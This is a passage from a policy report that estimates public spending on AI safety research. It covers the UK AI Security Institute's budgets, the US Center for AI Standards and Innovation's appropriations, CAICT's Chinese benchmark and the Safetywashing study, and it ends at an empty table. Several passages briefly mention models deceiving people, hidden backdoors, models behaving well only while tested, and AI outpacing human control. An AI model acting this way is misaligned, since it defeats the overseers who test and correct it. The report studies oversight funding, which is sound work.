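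CAICT doesn't test everything in the framework each time. In late 2024 it tested 16 models against various attacks. Its early 2025 update reported only hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, and all 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In July 2025 CAICT assessed the security of 15 models that write code, rating two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. These changes in coverage can be easy to miss, even for a careful reader. Ding had concluded that the benchmark was shrinking to hallucination, but later wrote in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that he had missed the coding tests.

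Version 2.0 is the clearest sign that CAICT takes loss of control seriously, because its framework explicitly includes the danger. But the first results of 2026 dealt with agents that run on personal devices, and the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories. AI Safety in China said it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest. Counting the whole benchmark as loss-of-control research because of the 2026 additions would therefore overstate the work, though dismissing it as censorship would leave out its most important part.

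### What changed when two institutes changed their names

Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes in 2025. In February the AI Safety Institute in London became the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament in a written statement that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit". He said the institute's work did not centre on bias or free speech, which other parts of his department handled. He also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in Fortune (2025) that its focus "from the start has been on security".

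When Rishi Sunak set up the institute in 2023, he described it somewhat differently, saying it would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme, as The Independent recalled. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was deeply concerned about the change, in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute's remit shrank under the broad definition, at least on paper, but hardly changed under the narrow one. In his statement, Kyle repeated a warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them, and called the institute critical to dealing with those risks.

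The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). MeriTalk reported that he complained of "censorship and regulations" used in the name of national security. The center would evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and look for malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

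Lutnick's three examples all concern attacks that people might carry out with AI. They don't rule out work on loss of control, but in mid-2025 the word "demonstrable" gave officials a reason to neglect a danger that researchers had seen mostly in laboratory tests. After the OpenAI incidents of 2026, officials could use the same word to justify studying that danger.

In September 2026 President Trump began a campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). The center has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In November the center sought comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices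 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" normally means the extra help a model gives someone with a task, such as making a weapon. A search for "AI" and "safety" in titles would find neither the center nor its guide.

The center had also stopped publishing its research by early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Measured by its papers, the center's work would appear to fall to zero, even if its staff were testing as many models as before.

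### Safety research that also makes models better

Some work improves both safety and capability. A model that makes fewer factual errors, for example, is both more reliable and a better product. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many safety benchmarks mainly measured how capable a model was. A company can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model, then call the result progress on safety.

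They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used the first principal component of these scores, the weighted combination along which the models differed most, as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they reversed the scores if necessary so that higher always meant safer, then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings by capability and by safety.

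| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives responses that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
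| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The correlation could depend as much on how researchers scored a property as on which property they tested. One measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy. The Brier score, another measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% because it also rewards correct answers.

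The models in the study are now well out of date, and the individual correlations may have changed. The reasons Ren and colleagues gave for mislabelling are more lasting. One is that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when a funder is offering money for safety, which directly affects public budgets. If a government announces a large safety programme, some of the later growth in safety research may come from researchers retitling old projects.

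The study is less useful for measuring concern about loss of control. Bias benchmarks did well on its test, although bias has little to do with losing control of AI. Interpretability is largely missing, because Ren and colleagues left out areas that had no well-established benchmarks. A correlation across many models also doesn't show what a particular project achieved. The study includes GPQA and QuALITY, for example, because researchers use them to test scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. If researchers keep the model the same and measure whether a new method helps people catch its mistakes, they learn something about supervision, even though the questions test knowledge. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular, which is a reason to check what each project held constant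 but not to dismiss the whole field.

### A rule for sorting grants and papers

Four questions are enough to sort most projects. They apply to what the researchers do, whatever the title or the name of the institute.

1. Does the project try to make AI systems reliable, secure, fair, explainable or harmless, or measure whether they are? (Blocking political views doesn't count.)
2. Would success mean more than that a model had become generally more capable?
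3. Is the concern that an AI system might act against or beyond the direction of the people responsible for it?
4. Do the researchers study that behaviour, or ways to detect or prevent it, instead of only mentioning it as a motive?

A project counts as safety research in the broad sense if the answers to the first two questions are yes, and in the narrow sense if the answers to all four are yes. The table applies this rule to five borderline cases, including a hypothetical grant for scalable oversight.

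| Project | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRiskEval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrow |
| Scalable oversight grant using GPQA | Yes | Yes, if the model stays the same | Yes | Yes | Narrow |
| NIST's guide on uplift | Yes | Yes | No | No | Broad |
| Chinese SafetyQA | Yes | Probably not | No | No | Probably neither |
| CAICT benchmark 2.0 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Split |

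The rule sorts research by subject, not quality, so CRiskEval counts as narrow even though a model's stated wishes may be a poor guide to its behaviour. The oversight grant would drop out of both totals if its only result were a model with a higher GPQA score. *Chinese SafetyQA*, by Tan, Zheng and colleagues, tests how accurately models answer factual questions about law, policy and ethics. A generally better-informed model would probably score higher, so the benchmark stays out of the totals despite its title, unless its scores turn out to measure something else.

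CAICT's benchmark has to be divided by type of test. Tests for deception and loss of control fit the narrow definition of AI safety research, tests for bias, privacy and misuse fit the broad one, and tests for politically sensitive content fit neither. Only the tests that CAICT actually runs should count as research output. If its accounts don't show what each part costs, spending under the narrow definition can only be given as a range, from zero to the cost of the whole benchmark.

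## Turning announcements into annual figures: the United Kingdom

The British government promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in 2023 and £240 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025. A fund for alignment research had reached £27 million by early 2026, and in October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for the Institute. These sums total £487 million, but comparing Britain with other countries requires knowing how much public money it spends on AI safety each year. The Institute's planned spending was £60–70 million a year before October 2026 and is now probably £90–100 million.

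Turning an announced sum into an annual figure takes six corrections: for the stage of the budget, the period it covers, double counting, partners' contributions, prices and exchange rates, and transfers between departments. Britain is the best country for learning them because it publishes the most. Until July 2026 the Institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had published the Institute's planned budget for every year to 2030.

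### Plans, votes and money spent

In the UK, a Spending Review sets limits for several years, Parliament votes the money one financial year (April to March) at a time, and departments report what they spent after the year has ended. These three stages correspond roughly to authorisation, appropriation and outturn. The 2025 Spending Review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30. Research counts as capital, so the Institute's plan runs to 2029–30.

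For 2025–26, DSIT first allocated the Institute £66 million. In a February memorandum to Parliament, DSIT (2026) raised the figure to £69.0 million. It gave no reason for the extra £3 million because it explained only changes of more than 10%.

Parliament votes on a few large totals, such as DSIT's capital budget of £14.5 billion, and the department divides them up, so neither figure is strictly an appropriation. The Institute's £69.0 million comes from a table of research spending. DSIT supplied the table as background at the request of a parliamentary committee and warned that it wasn't a firm commitment.

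The Institute's actual spending is harder to find. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) broke down the £15.5 billion it spent in 2025–26, but the main chart has no separate entry for the Institute. The Institute's costs are probably part of the £198 million for the digital, broadcasting and media sectors, because that budget line also covers AI.

The £69 million is a plan, and the Institute's actual spending could differ from it by several million pounds. In February 2026, with less than two months of the financial year left, DSIT expected another of its research bodies, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, to spend £183.7 million. The annual report puts ARIA's spending at £152 million, about 17% less. If the Institute fell short by the same proportion, it spent £57 million, though there is no particular reason to think it did. The department as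 a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office (2025).

Even a reliable outturn can mislead if a payment moves from one year to another. In its memorandum, DSIT attributes a large rise in the Met Office's research spending to a £95 million supercomputer payment that slipped from 2024–25 into 2025–26. When DSIT (2025) published its research plans to 2030, it said that it might move money between years or take it from failing projects, and that the plans might not match the outturn.

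The sensible rule is to use the outturn where there is one and the latest revised plan otherwise, and always to label which it is. For the Institute in 2025–26, the figure is £69 million, from the latest revised plan.

### A four-year total and a missing year

The £240 million was a small cut in annual funding, though it sounded like the Institute's largest award. It covers four years, from 2026–27 to 2029–30, at £60 million a year, which is 13% less than the £69 million planned for the year before. In a footnote to the table, DSIT said the money would maintain the Institute's current operations.

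The same £240 million is also easy to count several times. Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, a report on DSIT's settlement in 2025, lists it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. That October, the UK government listed it again among the allocations in a £55 billion research settlement. DSIT's annual report mentioned it again in July 2026 as "continued investment". Adding the three mentions together would give £720 million. Adding the totals for the action plan and the research settlement would also count the Institute's funding twice, even though neither total mentions the Institute by name.

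The opposite error is to mistake a relabelled budget for a new one. The table in DSIT's memorandum shows the Institute's research spending rising from nothing in 2024–25 to £69 million the next year, and the memorandum explains that the Institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". That can't be literally true, since Rishi Sunak set it up in 2023 and ministers renamed it in February 2025. DSIT had also described the original £66 million as continued investment. Most likely, the Institute got its own line in the research budget in April 2025, and its earlier costs are somewhere else in the accounts.

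Around the start of the 2023–24 financial year, the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the Institute. Estimates for the period before the Institute got its own budget line have to rely on this sum. If it paid for everything in that period, it lasted two years, at an average of £50 million a year. Spending was probably lower than that in the first year, when the taskforce was still hiring, and higher in the second.

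| Financial year | Annual figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 and 2024–25 | About £50 million | Estimate, with the taskforce's £100 million spread evenly |
| 2025–26 | £66 million | First allocation |
| 2025–26 | £69 million | Revised plan, February 2026 |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million | Plan before the October 2026 package |

On these figures, the Institute's budget grew by about 40% between its first two years and its third, and was then due to fall slightly.

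DSIT's annual report says the Institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The AI minister gave the same number of technical experts in October 2026 (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Dividing the £69 million budget by 100 gives £690,000 per person, far more than a British civil servant earns, so much of the money must go on computing power, outside grants and other staff. Comparing safety institutes by headcount could therefore give quite different results from comparing them by budget.

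### Partners' money and the Alignment Project

Governments tend to announce a programme's total value, including contributions from others. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the Institute, is a good example. It matters more than one would expect from its size because alignment is loss-of-control research in the narrow sense, whereas much of the Institute's other work is not.

The fund opened in 2025 with £15 million. By early 2026 it had £27 million and was supporting 60 projects. The funders include OpenAI, other companies and other governments, so British public money is only part of each total.

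OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of the £27 million, which leaves at most £21.4 million from everyone else. Amazon's cloud-computing business also offered researchers up to £5 million in computing credits, which let them use its machines without paying. If the £27 million includes those credits, at most £16.4 million remains, including the foreign governments' contributions.

The AI Security Institute's gr 	figures suggest a lower estimate. The Institute puts its grant funding at more than £15 million. In March 2025, the UK government launched a £5 million Challenge Fund under the Institute for research on threats such as AI misuse and failures in critical systems. If the £15 million includes that fund and excludes partners' money, roughly £10 million is left for alignment. The British public share of the Alignment Project would then be between £10 million and £21 million, or about two-fifths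 to four-fifths of the headline total.

Spread over two years, a plausible length for research grants, this comes to £5–11 million a year. Most of it probably comes from the Institute's own budget, so adding it to the £60 million or £69 million would count that part twice.

When the Institute announced the first grants, it planned to open a second round in summer 2026. That round could use new British money, new partners' money or whatever remained of the £27 million, so an observer shouldn't count it until the funders and awards are public.

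An observer should still record what partners pay, because a government worried about loss of control may spend little of its own money when partners also fund the work.

### Prices, exchange rates and a department that disappeared

A budget of £60 million a year for four years buys less each year as prices rise. If prices rise by 2% a year, the Institute's £60 million in 2029–30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices. That is 20% less than the £69 million planned for 2025–26, although the published plan shows a fall of only 13% in cash terms. The Institute's costs may not follow general inflation, because salaries for AI researchers have risen much faster than most prices, while the cost of a given amount of computing has tended to fall.

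Comparing countries requires converting pounds to dollars. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £60 million is $80 million and £69 million is $93 million.

Converting pounds to dollars works well for computing power, which costs much the same everywhere, but less well for salaries. A researcher in London usually costs less than one in San Francisco, so the Institute's $80 million probably buys more research than it would in California. Exchange rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI, so it is better to measure growth in a country's spending in its own currency and use dollars only to compare countries in the same year.

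The last correction is for money that moves between departments. DSIT took over government cyber security from the Cabinet Office in June 2025. Its accounting statement lists this as one of four such changes that year (DSIT, 2026). DSIT then restated its 2024–25 spending as if it had already been responsible for cyber security. Anyone who compared the original figure for one year with the restated figure for the next would see growth that never happened. Money can also leave during the year. DSIT transferred a net £65 million of its 2025–26 capital budget to other departments, and someone adding up several departments' original budgets and final spending could count that money twice.

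In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the science and technology department with the business and trade department and returned responsibility for digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). The next set of accounts may therefore show the Institute's money under a different department and heading. It is safer to track the money by the Institute's name than by department, though the name has also changed once.

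### The October 2026 package

Four days before his Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, announced a set of AI investments that Reuters and Sky News put at about £600 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the main items. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up ten of them to get £621 million and notes that the government never gave that total.

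| Item | £ million | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Detect biological threats and prepare treatments |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Test AI systems, do research and develop standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Find weaknesses in infrastructure with AI tools |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Improve cyber defences with AI agents |
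| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | Invest in British AI companies |
| Research and procurement | 60 | Support domestic technology |
| Local partnerships | 30 | Support regional AI development |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Study AI and the economy |
| Chip-design academy | 18 | Train chip designers |
| AI challenge prize | 15 | Reward AI development |
| **Total** | **621** | |

The first four items make up the £415 million for security, two-thirds of the total. Most of that money is not for AI safety research, even in the broad sense. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to look for dangerous pathogens, and the two cyber programmes, worth £130 million together, will use it to defend computer networks. Better cyber defences might also slow down an AI system that had escaped, but the purpose of these projects is to protect the country with AI, not to make AI itself safer. That leaves the Institute's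 £120 million, or 19% of the total. A few of the other projects may also deserve to count, such as some in the Cyber Shield's £25 million challenge fund.

The biosecurity laboratory is another example of why partners' contributions need to be excluded from public spending figures. It will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic combined. EconoTimes reports that this support consists of computing, access to models and technical help, not cash. Taxpayers will fund only a third of what a headline could reasonably call a £300 million laboratory. The companies presumably value their credits at the price they charge customers, which is more than the credits cost to supply, and some credits may go unused.

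The £621 million also combines sums for different periods. EconoTimes gives a period for only one of the ten items, the AI Economics Institute's £23 million over three years. The Treasury separately promises £10 million a year for research on how AI will affect jobs and industry, which may partly overlap with the £23 million. The Treasury's list of security measures has no dates, so the £120 million could cover anything from one year to the rest of the decade. The table adds it to the £60 million a year that the Institute was already due to receive.

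| If the £120 million covers | Extra each year | Institute's annual budget | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million | $240 million |
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million | $160 million |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million | $134 million |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million | $121 million |

The £120 million will most likely be spread over three or four years, because the Institute's existing plan ends in March 2030. That would raise its annual budget to between £90 million and £100 million, at least half more than under the earlier plan and about a third to a half more than in 2025–26. If the £120 million were counted as annual spending, the budget would appear to be triple the earlier one. The Treasury calls the money additional, so it is presumably new to the Institute. It may still have come from another science programme, in which case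 the British government is spending more on AI safety but no more on research overall.

The Treasury didn't divide the £120 million by subject, so how much of it could concern loss of control is a matter of judgement. The description covers testing, research and technical standards, each of which could deal with misuse, loss of control or both. Kyle's February 2025 letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee supports a low estimate, because he illustrated the Institute's focus with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI. But the Institute also leads the Alignment Project, and some of its tests, such as those of hacking skills, are relevant to both misuse and loss of control.

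A quarter to a half seems a fair range for the share that goes to loss-of-control research. That gives £30–60 million of the £120 million in new money, or 5–10% of the £621 million. The same shares of the Institute's likely total budget give about £22–50 million a year, or $30–67 million. This estimate leaves out loss-of-control spending by other public bodies, such as ARIA, and could be too high or too low. It is still a much better figure to compare with another country's spending than £621 million, or even £120 million. It does not show whether the increase means that ministers have become more afraid of losing control.

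### The Institute's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, a month after the package, the Institute's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter giving their view of the danger (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages from it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the MP Liam Byrne published a transcript (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

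In the first passage, the directors, whose staff test AI models, write that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They say it is highly uncertain how far this process will go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. The second passage is plainly about loss of control. In it, they warn that AI may be on course to improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it, though they stress that they are very unsure of this.

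The directors also write that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). The same article, from Reuters, attributes a stronger claim to the letter, that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment between the two passages from the letter. An observer who relied on the news report would overstate the Institute's certainty.

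Burnham's warning also drew on the Institute's measurements of how long a cyber task AI could complete on its own. That length had been doubling every eight months, but by February it was doubling in less than five, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still (Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). At the eight-month rate, the length grows about 2.8-fold a year, and at a five-month rate it grows more than fivefold. The Institute's budget, even on the generous reading of the October package, is growing by about 50% a year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since testing a model that is five times as capable needn't cost five times as much, but longer tasks generally take more time and computing to test.

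Neither passage Burnham read out mentions money. The letter came after the October package, so it can't have prompted the £120 million, though the directors may have told ministers similar things in private beforehand. A government that takes their warning seriously is also more likely to protect their budget. That is a reason for some caution about the letter as evidence of the risk, but their admission of uncertainty makes them more credible.

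Burnham answered with four principles for an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The third, which could prove expensive, calls for independent experts to check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies' laboratories. If Britain supplied many of those experts, the Institute would need considerably more than its hundred or so technical staff. Narayan had already compared the task with policing the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament created a factory inspectorate for those mills in 1833, starting with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

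## Public money in the United States and other countries with safety institutes

Most of the world's leading AI models are built by companies in the United States, but the American safety institute gets only about $10 million a year. The British institute was due to get about eight times as much even before the October 2026 package. American federal agencies also pay for safety research through science grants, military programmes and intelligence contracts, but nobody publishes the total. Excluding military and intelligence work, visible American spending on AI safety research, broadly defined, is somewhere between $10 million and $60 million a year.

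### What Congress gives the American center

The American institute, which is part of NIST, appears in most budget documents under its second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In Congress, one group of committees authorises spending and another appropriates the money each year. The agency then obligates the money by signing contracts and making other binding commitments to pay. Obligations are the closest figure to actual spending in NIST's budget documents.

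For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement and allowed up to $10 million of that to go through the center, according to Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending bills. Several larger figures have been cited for later years, but Congress has granted none of them.

| Amount for the center | Fiscal years | What it is |
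|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | 2026 | Appropriation |
| $27 million | 2027 | The president's request |
| $20 million a year | 2027–2032 | Authorisation in a bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 |
| $100 million a year | 2027–2032 | Proposed amendment to that bill, which its sponsor withdrew |

The $27 million comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which adds $16 million to a base of $11 million. The presentation *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) gives $28 million instead, probably because it counts an adjustment of $0.9 million twice. This adjustment to NIST's overall AI budget, mainly for inflation, seems to have raised the center's $10 million to the base of $11 million. Gates and Szakal then added the AI budget's full $17 million increase to that base, although the increase includes the same adjustment.

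The House bill would give the center a basis in law for the first time, and the science committee approved it unanimously. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman also wanted more than $20 million, but Obernolte withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The bill only authorizes spending, so even if it had allowed $100 million, the appropriations committees could still have granted $10 million.

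Fiscal year 2027 began in October without a full budget. A stopgap law is keeping agencies open until 11 December, and funding levels remain unsettled, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually continue the previous year's rate of spending, so the center is probably still receiving about $10 million a year. ABC News gave the same figure in November.

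The president's request is better evidence of concern than its size suggests, because it would cut almost everything else at NIST. Excluding the one-off projects that members of Congress add for their districts, NIST's funding would fall by 28%, from $1,184 million to $854 million. AI is the only programme whose funding would rise faster than inflation, while quantum science and biotechnology would each lose about a third of theirs. Officials who had to find cuts across the agency still proposed spending more on testing AI. But the request is not binding, and a president can ask for money knowing that Congress may refuse.

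### What the money is for

NIST gives the purpose of the increase as speeding up AI innovation, spreading American AI abroad and securing the country's "technological and marketplace dominance". Of the extra $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, including for threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations that promote AI which "protects free speech and American values". (The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, confuses the $11 million for testing with the center's existing base, which happens to be the same amount.)

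The testing would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and weaknesses in Chinese models. Most of this counts as safety research under the broad definition. Checking a model for American values is closer to the Chinese tests of political content, which neither definition includes. The budget justification doesn't mention AI systems escaping human control, though the testing money could pay for work on it. NIST submitted the budget in April, before the worst of the incidents at OpenAI.

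Congress has come closer to addressing loss of control. In June the House Science Committee amended Obernolte's bill to have the center assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems work to improve AI. Another amendment added research on interpretability. Both passed by voice vote, and neither provided funding. The amendments still suggest that some members of Congress want the center to study loss of control, or at least the developments that might lead to it.

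NIST planned to measure the center's success by the number of evaluation reports it published on leading models. It promised eight reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it, rising to 12 and five by 2031. But the center has since stopped publishing its research, so that measure can't be used for now. Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News.

### Staff and unspent money

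The center's headcount is hard to establish because NIST's budget tables combine the staff for all of NIST's AI work. That work employed the equivalent of 67 full-time people in fiscal year 2025 and should employ 82 in 2026 and 111 in 2027 if Congress approves the increase. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has more than three times the center's staff, which suggests the center has a few dozen people.

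The request includes 34 new posts, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. The average salary would be about $146,000. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that, so the center might struggle to fill the posts even if it gets the money. Pay and benefits would account for only about a third of the $16 million, partly because NIST expects a quarter of the posts to be vacant in the first year. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services and equipment.

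Money that NIST leaves unspent in one year can also make its funding appear to grow much more the next year than it did. In fiscal year 2025, NIST had a budget of $51 million for AI but obligated only $38 million. In 2026, it had a budget of $56 million and planned to obligate $70 million, covering most of the difference with leftover money. Its planned obligations were therefore 83% higher than the previous year's obligations, although Congress had raised the budget by only 10%. Someone who looked only at obligations might conclude that the government had become much more worried about AI between the two years.

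### Science grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the computing research at American universities. It requested $655.2 million for AI in fiscal year 2027, according to the House Science Committee. The request covers all kinds of AI research and does not list a separate amount for safety. If just 2% went to safety, that would be about $13 million, more than Congress gives the center.

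The most relevant NSF programme is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which supports research on making AI systems behave safely in conditions their designers didn't expect. NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in 2023. Over three years, a common length for NSF grants, that is less than $4 million a year. The charity Open Philanthropy helped pay for the programme, so the public share is even smaller.

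Safety grants could shrink without any official deciding to cut them. The request would reduce NSF's whole budget from $8.75 billion to just under $4 billion, and the agency expects it would then fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. A proposal on alignment would face the same odds as one on geology. Congress refused a similar cut for 2026, but if it accepted this one, a fall in NSF's safety research would be very weak evidence of what the government believed about AI.

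Each year the federal government publishes a supplement to the president's budget on computing and AI research. It covers a group of programmes for which NSF alone requested $821.3 million in 2027. The supplement could in principle give a total for AI safety spending, but past editions break down AI spending by agency, not by purpose, and have no category for AI safety. They do have one for cybersecurity and privacy, but it mostly covers the protection of ordinary computers and data, so including it in a count of safety spending would greatly inflate the total.

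### Military and intelligence research

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's main sponsor of experimental technology, has funded safety research under other names for years. Its Explainable AI programme developed ways for military users to understand a model's decisions. Another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, dealt with attackers who alter an image or other input to fool a model, rather than with models that deceive people, so it counts as safety research only in the broad sense.

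The intelligence agencies have a similar sponsor, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), whose budget is classified. Its TrojAI programme looked for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training to make it misbehave on cue. This work is relevant to loss of control because a method that finds a planted trigger might also find a model that behaves well only while people are testing it.

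Some money with "security" in its description doesn't belong in the count. In 2025 Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, $115 million to speed up its national-security work with AI. That money pays for using AI, and most of it probably has nothing to do with making AI safer. The agency has also done safety research on misuse by testing a company's chatbots for dangerous nuclear knowledge, partly in classified settings, but the cost of those tests isn't public.

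Classified budgets are large enough that they could easily include more safety research than the government discloses. In fiscal year 2024, Congress gave $76.5 billion to the National Intelligence Program, which covers most of the civilian intelligence agencies. A project with the center's entire budget would use 0.013% of that. The government keeps at least some of its work on dangerous AI unpublished, including the White House's framework for evaluating advanced models.

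The government probably keeps some kinds of safety research secret more than others. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is dangerous to publish, and a military that finds a way to fool an enemy's AI will keep the method secret. Alignment methods are of little use unless the companies that build the models adopt them, so the government has less reason to classify them. If so, secret spending could add a good deal to the American total under the broad definition and much less under the narrow one. This reasoning is weaker for research on keeping the military's own AI agents under control, which the Pentagon might well classify.

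The range of $10 million to $60 million a year excludes all of this. The low end is the center's budget alone. The high end adds the rest of the $56 million that Congress gave NIST for AI in 2026 and about $4 million a year for NSF's safety programme. The high end is too high to the extent that NIST's AI staff measure ordinary performance, and too low if other NSF grants also deal with safety. For loss-of-control research, a fair range is almost nothing to about $10 million, compared with an estimated $30–67 million at the British institute.

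### The 2024 comparison, brought up to date

In September 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, compared what governments had announced for their AI safety institutes. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) found that the United States had announced the least, at most $10 million for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore had all announced more. The paper also said that the American institute worked in a leaky building.

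The comparison used totals that covered different numbers of years. The Center for AI Policy acknowledged this and said that American funding would be "middling at best" if annualised. It had to assume that the EU's initial budget would last five years, because the EU hadn't given a timeframe.

The annual figures now look like this, with the smaller currencies converted at roughly their 2025 rates:

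- The United States still provides about $10 million, which buys less than it did in 2024. The $27 million request would put it second only to Britain.
- Britain's institute probably has £90–100 million a year after the October package, or 12 to 13 times the American amount.
- The EU's initial €46.5 million comes to about $11 million a year on the five-year assumption.
- Canada promised C$50 million over five years, which is about $7 million a year.
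- Singapore provides S$10 million a year, or about $8 million.

The United States spends less than Britain, and the comparison with the EU is too close to call. It also appears to spend less than Canada and Singapore, but not once the totals are annualised. Relative to the size of its economy, it spends less than all of them. Canada spends roughly ten times as much of its national income on its institute as the United States does. That is the reverse of what Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO, where the larger allies tended to carry more than their share. American officials may be leaving the work to companies, which would be free riding on the private sector rather than on other countries.

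Journalists' comparisons with Britain vary for simpler reasons. ABC News put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which is right if Britain's budget is the £60 million a year it had planned before October. Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times the center's funding. That would be right if the center had about $14 million, but the ratio may come from dividing £60 million by $11 million without converting the pounds to dollars.

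### Eight other institutes

Outside Britain and the United States, governments publish much less about their spending. In the table, "not reported" means there is no established public figure for the institute alone, not that the amount is zero.

| Institute | Public money a year | Staff | Mandate | Legal powers | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
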